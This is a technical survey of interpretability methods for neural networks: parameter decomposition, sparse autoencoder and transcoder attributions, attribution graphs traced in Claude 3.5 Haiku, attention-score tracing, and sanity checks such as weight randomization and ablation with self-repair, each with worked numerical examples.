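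Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) keeps SPD's random multipliers and adds a search for the most damaging ones, because random removal can easily miss a harmful combination. Suppose 10,000 pieces have an importance of zero, and removing any one would shift the target by 0.001, up for half of them and down for the other half. With random multipliers, these shifts mostly cancel and typically leave a total of about 0.03. Removing only the half that shift the target in the same direction changes it by 5. VPD uses gradients to search for such combinations during training, subject to the same limits on the multipliers. It also penalizes pieces that are important on many tokens, because a single piece sometimes had two unrelated functions.

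#### How much of the model it captures

VPD had room for 38,912 pieces but used only about 10,000. On average, 205 were important at each position in a text, or about 2% of those in use. The table shows how well the model predicted new text when the pieces replaced its original weights. The last column shows how far through training the original model was when it reached the same loss.

| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
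|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random multipliers | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The increase from 2.71 to 2.94 matters because even small improvements take a lot of computation late in training. A model that uses only its important pieces is about as good as the original was after 12% of its training. The short list of pieces therefore explains most of the model's predictions, but it leaves out much of what the model learned later.

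The search for damaging multipliers is a harsher test. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320, by which point the output was unrelated to the original. So some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but they don't think a decomposition should withstand every possible combination, because a search can add up tiny effects that would almost never coincide in practice, as in the example with 10,000 pieces. They have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough.

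#### Comparison with learned dictionaries

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders, which are dictionaries that predict a layer's output from its input. They replaced all four neuron blocks at once and measured how much the model's loss increased. At the same sparsity, the loss increased less with VPD than with transcoders, whether the researchers counted active pieces per matrix, active pieces per block, or active parameters.

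But the transcoders had been trained to match activations layer by layer, while VPD had been trained to match the model's output. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained and evaluated the methods on a range of matched objectives, VPD no longer dominated. Much of its original lead may therefore have come from training on the output, as with the end-to-end SAEs, rather than from decomposing weights. VPD's one remaining advantage was that it performed more consistently when the test differed from its training objective, while the transcoders overfitted to theirs.

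In one test of interpretability, a language model had to find the one text that did not belong among several that activated the same piece or feature. VPD's pieces did about as well as the features of ordinary transcoders, and better than those of end-to-end transcoders. VPD did well only after the researchers ignored importances below 0.1, which barely changed the decomposed model's loss.

The evidence on feature splitting is clearer. Bushnaq and colleagues trained four versions of VPD with between half and four times the original number of available pieces. Each version used 6,500 to 7,000 pieces, by a slightly stricter count. In the transcoders, the number of features used grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. Sparsity and reconstruction also stayed about the same across the four VPD runs, which supports the claim that the pieces reflect the network rather than the capacity of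 the method.

#### Attention and editing

Decomposing weights also shows that some computations span several attention heads. In the model's second layer, one piece of the query weights and one piece of the key weights, each spread across several heads, together direct attention to recent tokens. Removing the query piece greatly reduced this attention, while removing most other query pieces had very little effect. Someone who studied the heads separately would see parts of the same mechanism in several of them.

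Because the pieces are weights, researchers can edit them directly. Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece that was active at the start of emoticons and changed its output so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. The edit worked, but a standard fine-tuning method with 947 examples was better both at producing the right symbol and at leaving other text unchanged. With only 10 examples, fine-tuning disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit but disturbed the rest of the dataset more. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they picked a task with a few suitable pieces, so the edit is only a proof of concept.

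A list of important components does not show how they work together to produce an output, so Bushnaq and colleagues went back to gradient attributions to trace the connections. They warn that gradients tend to underestimate an effect that passes through a saturated attention head. The same kind of error is why SPD no longer used attributions in training.

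## Tracing one output of a language model

Thousands of learned features can be active when a language model predicts a single word. The simplest way to explain the prediction is to rank these features by how much each contributed to that word's score. An attribution graph gives a fuller explanation by also tracing what activated those features, back to the words of the prompt.

### Ranking features by their contributions

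In March 2024, three researchers at Anthropic looked for the features that led an 18-layer language model to complete "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". They had trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at layer 9, and they scored each of its features at the word "Jordan" with the rule for a factor's attribution:

attribution of feature *i* = *aᵢ* × (*dᵢ* · *g*)

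Here *aᵢ* is the feature's activation, *dᵢ* is its direction and *g* is the gradient at that word. The target was the score of "basketball" minus the score of "golf", which cancels the contributions of features that promote all sports equally.

One feature ranked clearly above the rest, and the texts that activated it most contained terms such as "layup" and "point guard". The same procedure found a baseball feature for Babe Ruth and a tennis feature for Serena Williams, so information about the sport was already present at the athlete's name by layer 9.

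The ranking, which came from a single prompt, also showed that features responding to the ends of names, such as one for "Judas Priest", contributed significantly for Jordan and Ruth but not for Williams. The researchers guessed that the model links tennis to the first name "Serena" but links the other two athletes' sports only to their full names. To test this, they changed the surnames of a handful of athletes to "Smith". The model kept its original prediction in exactly the cases where the "Judas Priest" feature had contributed little. The sample was small, and the researchers called their notes preliminary.

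This procedure uses directions *dᵢ* that training fixed before anyone chose an output to explain, rather than factorizing a matrix of attributions. The prompt fixes the activations *aᵢ*, so only the gradient *g* depends on the target. Like factors of the activations, the features are the same for every target and cannot adapt to it. If the dictionary splits something the output depends on among ten features, the ranking lists all ten.

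### Why the reconstruction error counts as a component

An SAE never rebuilds the activations perfectly. The error has its own attribution, which can be large even when the error is small, as in the earlier four-input example. Dropping the error would also change the input to every later layer, so the researcher would be explaining a different computation. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats the errors as components alongside the features. In Pythia-70M, the errors of their SAEs accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, more than removing those in the attention layers and neuron blocks did.

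An error component has a contribution but no label, so it shows how much of the output the features leave unexplained, but not what they fail to capture.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues extended the ranking to every layer and added connections between features. They used pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and their target was the difference between the log probabilities of "are" and "is". They estimated how patching each feature and error from one prompt to the other would affect this difference. Attribution patching underestimated the effect in the earliest layers, so they used integrated gradients with ten steps. They kept the components with large estimated effects, then selected connections in a similar way.

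To test a circuit, Marks and colleagues fixed everything outside it at its average value and measured what share of the model's performance remained. On subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 components preserved most of the performance, while preserving half took around 1,500 neurons. They warn that this comparison is unfair, since each error component is a whole vector and a neuron is one number. They also count single coordinates of the residual stream as neurons, which may partly explain why Arora and colleagues later needed only about a hundred neurons for a similar task.

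Marks and colleagues annotated by hand a circuit that handles sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete", not "managers". Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the end of the relative clause and carry that information there. The circuit had 86 components, few enough to annotate, but preserved only 21% of the model's performance.

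The circuits were still useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize professions, using data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A human reviewer then inspected the circuit and removed the features that seemed irrelevant to the task. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the share of its answers that matched the gender of the person described fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

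### From a ranking to a graph

The connections in these circuits are only estimates. A block of neurons often lies between two SAE features, and its non-linear functions make the effect of one feature on the other depend on everything else that is active. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) avoided the problem by replacing the neuron blocks with transcoders. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed this idea at Anthropic into the attribution graph. The procedure is as follows:

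1. Train transcoders to imitate the model's neuron blocks.
2. Run the prompt, and hold the attention patterns and normalization factors at their recorded values.
3. Add the transcoders' errors back as fixed inputs.
4. Compute the contribution of every active feature to every later feature and to the output.
5. Remove the parts of the graph with little influence on the output.
6. Group similar features by hand.
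7. Change features in the original model and see whether the predicted effects occur.

A transcoder predicts a neuron block's output from its input, so its features replace the neurons. Like an SAE feature, each transcoder feature has separate encoder and decoder directions.

Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer but can write to the outputs of all later neuron blocks. This shortens the graphs because models often repeat a feature in successive layers. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's counterpart, ordinary transcoders produced a path of seven consecutive Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version replaced them with features in layer 1. The team's largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024.

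Step 2 removes the remaining non-linear operations between features. An attention head computes how much to take from each earlier position, then copies a linear transformation of the information there. Once the amounts are fixed, this operation is linear. Normalization divides the residual stream by a number that depends on the stream, so fixing that number turns normalization into scaling by a constant.

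The contribution of feature *s* to a later feature *t* is then

*aₛ* × (*dₛ* · *J eₜ*)

where *aₛ* is the activation of *s*, *dₛ* is its decoder direction, and *eₜ* is the encoder direction of *t*. The matrix *J* carries *eₜ* back to the earlier layer and position through the fixed attention heads and the residual stream. A cross-layer feature has one such term for each layer it writes to before *t*. For the output, a vector for the word's score takes the place of *eₜ*.

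Suppose *s* has an activation of 2 and a decoder direction of (1, 2), and *t* has an encoder direction of (3, 1). If a single head connects them and passes on half of the vector, the contribution is 2 × 0.5 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 1) = 5.

### Where the contributions are exact

Once transcoders have replaced the neurons, freezing the attention patterns and normalization makes these contributions exact, but only in what Ameisen and colleagues call the local replacement model. This is the original model with transcoders in place of neurons, attention and normalization frozen, and the transcoders' errors on one prompt added back. On that prompt, it reproduces the original model's output scores exactly because the errors make up any difference, but it may respond to changes differently. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) likewise notes that the direct effects are exact but leave out a feature's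 influence on where the model attends.

Even within the replacement model, only direct contributions are exact. Suppose feature *t* above also receives −1 from another feature and 0.5 from an error. Its total input is exactly 5 − 1 + 0.5 = 4.5. Transcoder features stay at zero until their input passes a threshold. If the threshold for *t* is 3, halving the activation of *s* switches *t* off, because the total falls to 2. Multiplying the contributions along a path would not predict this.

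### Pruning the graph

A graph for a short prompt can have millions of connections. To decide what to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each contribution and scale the inputs of every component so that they sum to 1. If *A* is the resulting table, the influence of each component on each other one, over paths of any length, is

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

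Suppose a word's score receives 6 from feature X and −2 from feature Y, giving them influences of 0.75 and 0.25. If feature Z supplies half of Y's input, Z has an influence of 0.125. Y's influence is positive even though Y lowers the score, so influence measures importance, not a share of the score.

The standard setting keeps the components that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of components about tenfold and connections about 500-fold. Completeness here measures how much of the input to the important components comes from features or words that remain in the graph. It differs from the completeness of an attribution rule. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, the size of the graph varied with the threshold as follows.

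| Share of influence kept | Components | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (standard) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Even 55 components are a lot to read, so the researchers group features that play the same role in the prompt. When the 18-layer model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. The researchers grouped them because only the first letter of "digital" mattered to the answer and all three contributed to the same later features.

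### From "Austin" back to "Dallas"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". They asked whether the model first works out that the state is Texas or has memorized the answer.

The trace starts at the output and works backward. A group of features labelled "say Austin" raises the score of the word "Austin". This group receives input from two others. One, labelled "say a capital", promotes the names of capitals in general and receives input from features for the word "capital". The other represents Texas and receives input from features for "Dallas".

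The graph therefore contains the intermediate step through Texas, but it also contains shortcuts. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups contribute to "Austin" directly as well as through "say Austin", and "Dallas" has direct positive connections to "Austin". The model seems to use both two-step reasoning and a memorized association.

To check the graph, Lindsey and colleagues changed these groups in the original model. They had decided on the labels and groups before measuring the results.

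| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" barely changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Inhibit "capital" | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, and "Texas" barely changes |
| Inhibit "say a capital" | The model continues with something other than a capital |
| Inhibit "Texas" and activate "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

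The features for California came from a second prompt that had Oakland in place of Dallas. The swap is the most convincing result, because a memorized link between Dallas and Austin would not explain the output "Sacramento".

The other results need more careful interpretation. The researchers inhibited a group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original activations, because setting them to zero often had too little effect. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the features capture the real mechanisms incompletely. They also explain that direct connections are almost guaranteed to hold in these experiments, because the intervention and the graph use the same frozen attention and weights. The informative tests are therefore those of later steps, especially the model's answer.

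### Parallel routes to an answer

In the graph for the basketball prompt, one path runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general. Another runs from features for Michael Jordan to features for basketball, which raise the score of "basketball" and lower that of "football". The earlier ranking could not show the first path, because subtracting the score of "golf" cancels most of its effect.

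To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku also used parallel paths, one that computed the last digit and others that estimated the size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final digit of 36, the model confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final digit of 59 should give 92, since 6 + 6 = 12. The model answered 91, so the explanation is only partly right.

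A graph can also trace an output back to an unexpected place in the text. Lindsey and colleagues traced the word "rabbit" at the end of a rhyming line to features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the preceding line break, before the model had written any of the line. Changing these features at the line break affected the rhyme, but changing them at other positions did not. They found such features in about half of the poems they examined.

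### How much the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published cases as successes, but say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

More formal measures also show substantial gaps. In a test on words that the original 18-layer model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, running the transcoders without the error corrections left the most likely next word unchanged in about half of cases. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for this model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

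Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from errors. The completeness score gives partial credit for each step that features explain. The replacement score, as *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines it, is the share of the prompt's influence on the output that passes through no errors. If each step in a three-step chain gets 80% of its input from features and the rest from errors, completeness is 0.80 but the replacement score is 0.8³, or about 0.51.

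For one prompt, which the 18-layer model completed with "telephone", cross-layer transcoders had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Ordinary transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement scores differ so much because cross-layer transcoders have shorter paths, which leave fewer places for errors to enter.

A graph can have a high score even if the original model uses different mechanisms. To test whether the mechanisms match, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and recorded the effects on later features. The sizes of these effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence in the graphs. This is good support for using graphs to decide what to investigate, but not for treating individual numbers as predictions.

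The replacement model's predictions get worse in layers further from a change. One layer after the change, activations in the replacement model and the original moved in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies compounded over later layers, where the activation changes differed even more in size than in direction. Larger dictionaries made this worse, even though they reconstruct the activations better.

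Cross-layer features can also introduce errors. In the Copenhagen example, the ordinary transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The simpler cross-layer graph does not show this interaction, so it misrepresents the original model if the model works that way.

The method also requires training cross-layer transcoders in advance. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this takes about 210 hours on an H100 graphics processor for a model with 2 billion parameters and 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. After that, each graph is relatively quick to make. Lindsey and colleagues report that an experienced reader usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours, though experiments take longer.

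Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have since worked together to replicate and extend the method. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied it to a version of Gemma 3 that also processes images. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) used the graph to explain the score of a probe, a simple detector for a concept in the residual stream, instead of the score of a word. The graph shows what makes the concept detectable on a given prompt.

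### Explaining where the model attends

Freezing attention makes the contributions exact, but it also causes the method's most serious gap, which is that the graph does not explain why the model attended to a particular word. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier word "Sally", but it does not show that the model attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt" before. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but not to the fact that option B is 1945. Ameisen and colleagues write that graphs are essentially useless in many cases like these.

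Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed the gap. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is a product of the residual stream at two positions: the one the head is writing to (the query side) and the one it might read from (the key side). Writing each side as a sum of features gives

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ *aᵢ bⱼ* (*dᵢ* · *W dⱼ*) + terms for biases and errors

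where *aᵢ* and *bⱼ* are feature activations on the two sides and *W* is a matrix of the head's weights. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, and the terms add up to the score.

For "Sally", the important heads searched both for names in general and for the names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only in the attention scores of a small set of heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. In the multiple-choice question, the heads looked for a feature that marks correct answers.

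The pairs form a table, with query features as rows and key features as columns. When the aunt was called "Mary Sue", query features for "Mary" interacted with key features for the word after "Mary". Separately, query features for an aunt's or uncle's name interacted with key features for an aunt's or uncle's name. The two sets interacted little with each other, so the table has a rank of at least 2 and a single factor could not reproduce it.

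This extension is less exact. To assign each connection to particular heads, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so contributions through neuron blocks are no longer linear. The pairs also explain only the scores before the softmax, which makes the attention to each position depend on the scores of the others. Finding out why a head did not attend to another position still requires manual inspection.

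Adding features for the outputs of attention layers helped less. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found in *Progress on Attention* that these features were only moderately useful, because they were often easy to guess from the existing graph and did not explain why attention patterns form.

Another approach changes the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse. After this training, 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions accounted for 90% of the attribution behind a connection. The explanation is simpler, but it describes the retrained model, not the original.

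### Errors and inactive features

In some graphs, errors hide almost everything of interest. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capital letters, nearly all the components at the scrambled words were errors. Ameisen and colleagues could see the features associated with refusal but could not trace what had activated them. Transcoders are probably least accurate on unusual inputs like this one.

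Better transcoders have so far brought modest gains. *Cross-Layer TopK* lets layers share a fixed total of active features, so that layers that need more can use more. Over 100 prompts, this raised the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008 compared with giving every layer the same number. Another approach trains transcoders so that each feature depends on only a few earlier ones, but early trials on a very small model left large reconstruction errors.

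A graph that keeps all of the original neurons has no reconstruction error, but results are mixed on how well neurons work when the graph keeps only a few. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons whose activation exceeded a threshold. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) chose neurons by relevance propagation instead. With 10 to 100 active components, one public family of transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons, but another type did not. The same study used neurons to trace expressions of distress in Gemma 3 27B, so a useful graph does not always require a learned dictionary.

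Graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. These are active by default, but a familiar name suppresses them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, we need to know what suppressed these features, but the graph omits them because they are inactive.

Lindsey and colleagues found them by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and looking for features active on either prompt. This works when the researcher can think of a suitable second prompt. Without one, the researcher has tens of millions of inactive features to consider.

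### Grouping features automatically

Grouping features by hand is slow and subjective, but the features are often too specific to use on their own. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A mechanism that seems to use one "say 'during'" feature may therefore use different features on different prompts, which makes it hard to tell whether the mechanism is the same across prompts.

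Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their decoder directions and by their connections, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed, partly because the right grouping depends on the prompt. The three "digital" features belong together when only the first letter matters, but a question about digital cameras might require separating them.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method to reduce this manual work. ADAG also forms groups automatically, by clustering neurons. The features' contributions could also be factored over many related prompts. This would merge features whose contributions rise and fall together, but not the different "during" features if each is active on a different prompt.

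## Testing whether a factor caused the output

Someone judging a finished explanation can ask five questions about it. The table shows roughly how much compute is needed for six factors and 1,000 inputs, using ten integrated-gradients steps and 20 comparison groups per factor.

| Question | Extra computation |
|---|---|
| Do the attributions add up to the target, and how much is left in the remainder? | None |
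| Do the factors stay the same with another random seed, number of factors, sample or baseline? | Only new factorizations, except that a new baseline or new inputs need a new attribution table (10,000 forward and 10,000 backward passes) |
| Do the factors change when the network's weights are random? | One new attribution table per random network |
| Does removing a factor reduce the output more than removing similar groups does, and does it spare other outputs? | About 126,000 forward passes, plus more for other tasks |
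| Is the factor enough when everything else is gone? | About 126,000 forward passes |

The cheaper checks can expose a bad explanation, but only interventions on the trained network test a causal claim directly.

### The sum and the remainder

The first check on an attribution rule that satisfies completeness is whether its attributions add up to the change in the target. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) note in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* that the contributions within each layer add up to the response minus the response with that whole layer set to zero. These totals can differ between layers because zeroing different layers can leave different outputs.

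The factors and the remainder add up to the total even if the factors are random, so a correct sum can't be used to judge the groups. The size of the remainder is more informative because it measures how much of the table the groups account for.

But the groups can be wrong even when the remainder is small. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder and gave each the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%.

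The features the SAEs recovered were almost all common. Finding 3,200 features in 100 dimensions is much harder than finding six groups among 500 channels, so the recovery rates probably don't apply to NMF. But NMF has the same bias towards common patterns, because it also minimizes squared error over the whole table. A good overall fit is therefore weak evidence of a good fit on an unusual input, and the analyst should report the remainder for that input.

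### Repeating the factorization

To compare two runs, the analyst pairs each factor in one run with its closest match in the other, usually by cosine similarity. For non-negative factors, this similarity is never below zero, and one shared channel can make it high. For example, the factors (4, 3, 0) and (4, 0, 3) have a similarity of 0.64 although they share only the first channel. Matches across runs should therefore be clearly more similar than different factors within the same run.

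Each kind of change tests something different:

- **Random seed:** a factor that disappears with a new seed is one of several solutions that fit about equally well.
- **Number of factors:** with more factors, a group may split into narrower ones. That is harmless if their contributions still add up to the old group's. If its channels scatter among unrelated groups, the original group was probably an artefact of the chosen number.
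- **Sample:** factoring two halves of the inputs separately shows whether a group depends on a few unusual examples.
- **Baseline:** a new baseline asks a different question, so the factors may properly change.

The choice of reference value can matter a lot. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, used attribution patching to find the connections that GPT-2 Small needs for the names test. It scored the resulting subnetworks by how far their behaviour was from the full model's, where 0 is a perfect match and random subnetworks scored 0.75. Subnetworks found using reference values from a second prompt scored 0.03, while those found using average activations scored 0.29. Part of the gap arises because the evaluation also used values from a second prompt.

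Researchers seem to have tested stability mostly on SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies that found SAEs highly sensitive to their settings and random starts. Some evidence suggests that stability is worth checking in attributions too. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions both worked particularly well in a competition on the benchmark.

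Stable factors can still misrepresent how the network works. If two objects nearly always appear together in the images, every run will group their detectors together, even if the network uses those detectors separately.

### Randomizing the weights

An explanation of what a network learned should change when the network's learned weights are replaced with random ones. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps of input pixels change in this way. They randomized the weights of trained image classifiers layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the heatmaps before and after.

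Plain gradient heatmaps changed when parts of the network were randomized, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU, gave nearly the same heatmap however much of the network was random. Its heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

Heatmaps from integrated gradients and input times gradient still showed the outline of the bird in the photograph after several blocks of the network were randomized, and the absolute values kept a similar ranking. But the rank correlation between the original and new signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

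This happens because both methods multiply the gradient by the input, and the input stays the same. Suppose four components have activations of 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.

| | Gradients | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 1, −2, 1, 3 | 10, −2, 0.1, 0 |
| Random later layers | −1, 1, −2, 2 | −10, 1, −0.2, 0 |

The rank correlation between the two rows is 1 for absolute attributions, because the largest activation dominates in both, and −1 for signed attributions. An analyst who discards signs before factoring may therefore keep the part of the attributions that depends least on the network's later computation.

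For a hidden layer, the most useful version of the test randomizes only the layers above it. This changes the gradients but leaves the layer's activations the same. If the attribution factors and their signed loadings barely change, they describe what the layer detected, and an analyst could have found them by factoring the activations.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until they had memorized more than 95% of them. On handwritten digits, integrated gradients still showed the shape of the digit, so an analyst could have mistaken the heatmap for a sensible explanation. This version of the test requires training a second network, so it is rarely practical for large models.

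Later work made the test harder to interpret. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the data. On images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed as well as plain gradients did. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights make a network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier, so a heatmap might change for that reason alone. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence for a method. Failing it is more serious, but the analyst should repeat the test on inputs where different outputs depend on different parts of the input.

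#### Random comparisons for learned features

Similar checks have undermined some of the evidence for learned features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. When scored on how well a language model could describe them, the resulting features came close to those from a trained model. A clear description is therefore not evidence that the network learned the feature.

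Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE instead. They froze either the feature directions or the encoder at random values, or let each direction move only slightly from a random start. These SAEs scored 0.73 on editing facts in the model, against 0.72 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, and 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts with a few features.

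The version that lets directions move is less random than it sounds, because the directions have plenty of room to learn in a space with thousands of dimensions. Each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but it can also have a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start. The results still show that a high score needs to be compared with a random baseline. For a factorization, the analyst can hold the factors at random values, fit only the loadings, and measure how much worse the remainder and the later test results become.

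### Removing a factor

Ablation tests whether the output depends on a factor. The size of the effect means little without a comparison, because removing almost any part of a network changes the output somewhat.

At a minimum, the factor's effect should be compared with the effects of random groups of the same size. If the factor were itself a random group, it would have a larger effect than all of 20 others with a probability of 1 in 21, about 5%. But many channels are inactive on a given input and removing them does nothing, so the random groups should also match the factor's total activation. Groups from a factorization of the activations are a harder comparison, and the only one of these that shows whether using attributions helped. CODEC's ablations included this comparison, but the CoinRun edits did not. The analyst should run all of these tests on inputs that the factorization did not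 use.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, measure the effect of removing a group on a scale set by removing every candidate component:

removal score = (intact output − output without the group) / (intact output − output without any candidates)

They then subtract the average damage to other tasks from the group's removal score, counting any improvement on another task as zero damage. Suppose the output is 4 when the network is intact, 1 without the group and −2 without any of the candidates. The removal score is (4 − 1) / (4 − (−2)) = 0.5. If the scores on two other tasks are 0.1 and −0.2, the second counts as zero, so the average damage is 0.05 and the group's specific effect is 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45.

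Subtracting the damage done elsewhere can reverse the conclusion drawn from removal scores. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, the attention heads ranked highest by integrated gradients matched the best methods' removal scores on four of five tasks. On three tasks, however, their specific effect was negative, because removing them did more damage elsewhere than to the task itself. Many of the same heads ranked highly for every task, so they probably perform general computations that many outputs depend on.

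Across three language models and five tasks, ranking heads by exact ablation gave an average removal score of 0.64, compared with 0.56 for attribution patching and 0.51 for integrated gradients. These averages give extra weight to small groups. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked heads by the size of their effect, ignoring its direction, the score for exact ablation fell to 0.56. Such a ranking includes heads that lower the output, and removing those heads raises the output.

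#### What to put in the factor's place

Setting components to zero can put a network in a state that never occurs in use. Suppose the target is *h* − 10 and the activation *h* always lies between 10 and 12. When *h* is 12, the target is 2. Setting *h* to zero changes the target to −10, which is outside its normal range of 0 to 2.

| Replacement for *h* | New target | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −10 | 12 |
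| Average activation, 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Value from another input, 10 | 0 | 2 |

Zeroing the component changes the target by six times its original value, although *h* never varies by more than 2 on real inputs. *IBCircuit* (2026) warns that several kinds of replacement activations, including averages and values from other inputs, often fall outside the plausible range.

Mueller and colleagues take the values from a second input, so each component has a value that the network really produces. This helps, but the combination of values can still be unnatural if some components reflect one input and the rest reflect the other. The choice of second input also determines what the test can explain. In the names test, switching the two names helps explain why the model preferred one to the other, and inserting a random name helps explain why it preferred the right name to any other.

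A factor can be patched in the same way. If *v* is its direction with length 1, and *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the layer's activations on two inputs, the edited activations are

*h*₁ + (*v* · *h*₂ − *v* · *h*₁) *v*

This sets the first input's strength along *v* to that of the second input and leaves everything perpendicular to *v* unchanged. The analyst should still check the result for negative activations.

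#### When later components compensate

Removing a component can also change the output by less than the component contributed, because later parts of the network compensate for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair, or the Hydra effect.

Suppose a primary component has activation *h* = 3, a later backup has activation ReLU(2.5 − *h*), and the target is their sum. The primary keeps the backup's activation at 0, so the target is 3. Removing the primary raises the backup's activation to 2.5, so the target falls by only 0.5.

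| Measurement | Score for the primary |
|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 3 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.5 |
| Ablation | 0.5 |
| Ablation with the backup held at its original value | 3 |

All of these scores are correct. Activation times gradient shows that the primary supplied all of the output, and ablation shows that the network would have produced most of that output without the primary. Integrated gradients matches ablation here because its path passes through the values at which the backup is active.

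In GPT-2 Small on the names test, certain attention heads copy the correct name to the output, and a set of backup heads becomes more active when those primary heads are removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing the primary heads had an effect of only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for removing the backups. An analyst who relied on ablation would therefore rank the backups as more important. When the researchers held various later components at their original values, the order reversed, with effects of 1.16 for the primary heads and 0.60 for the backups.

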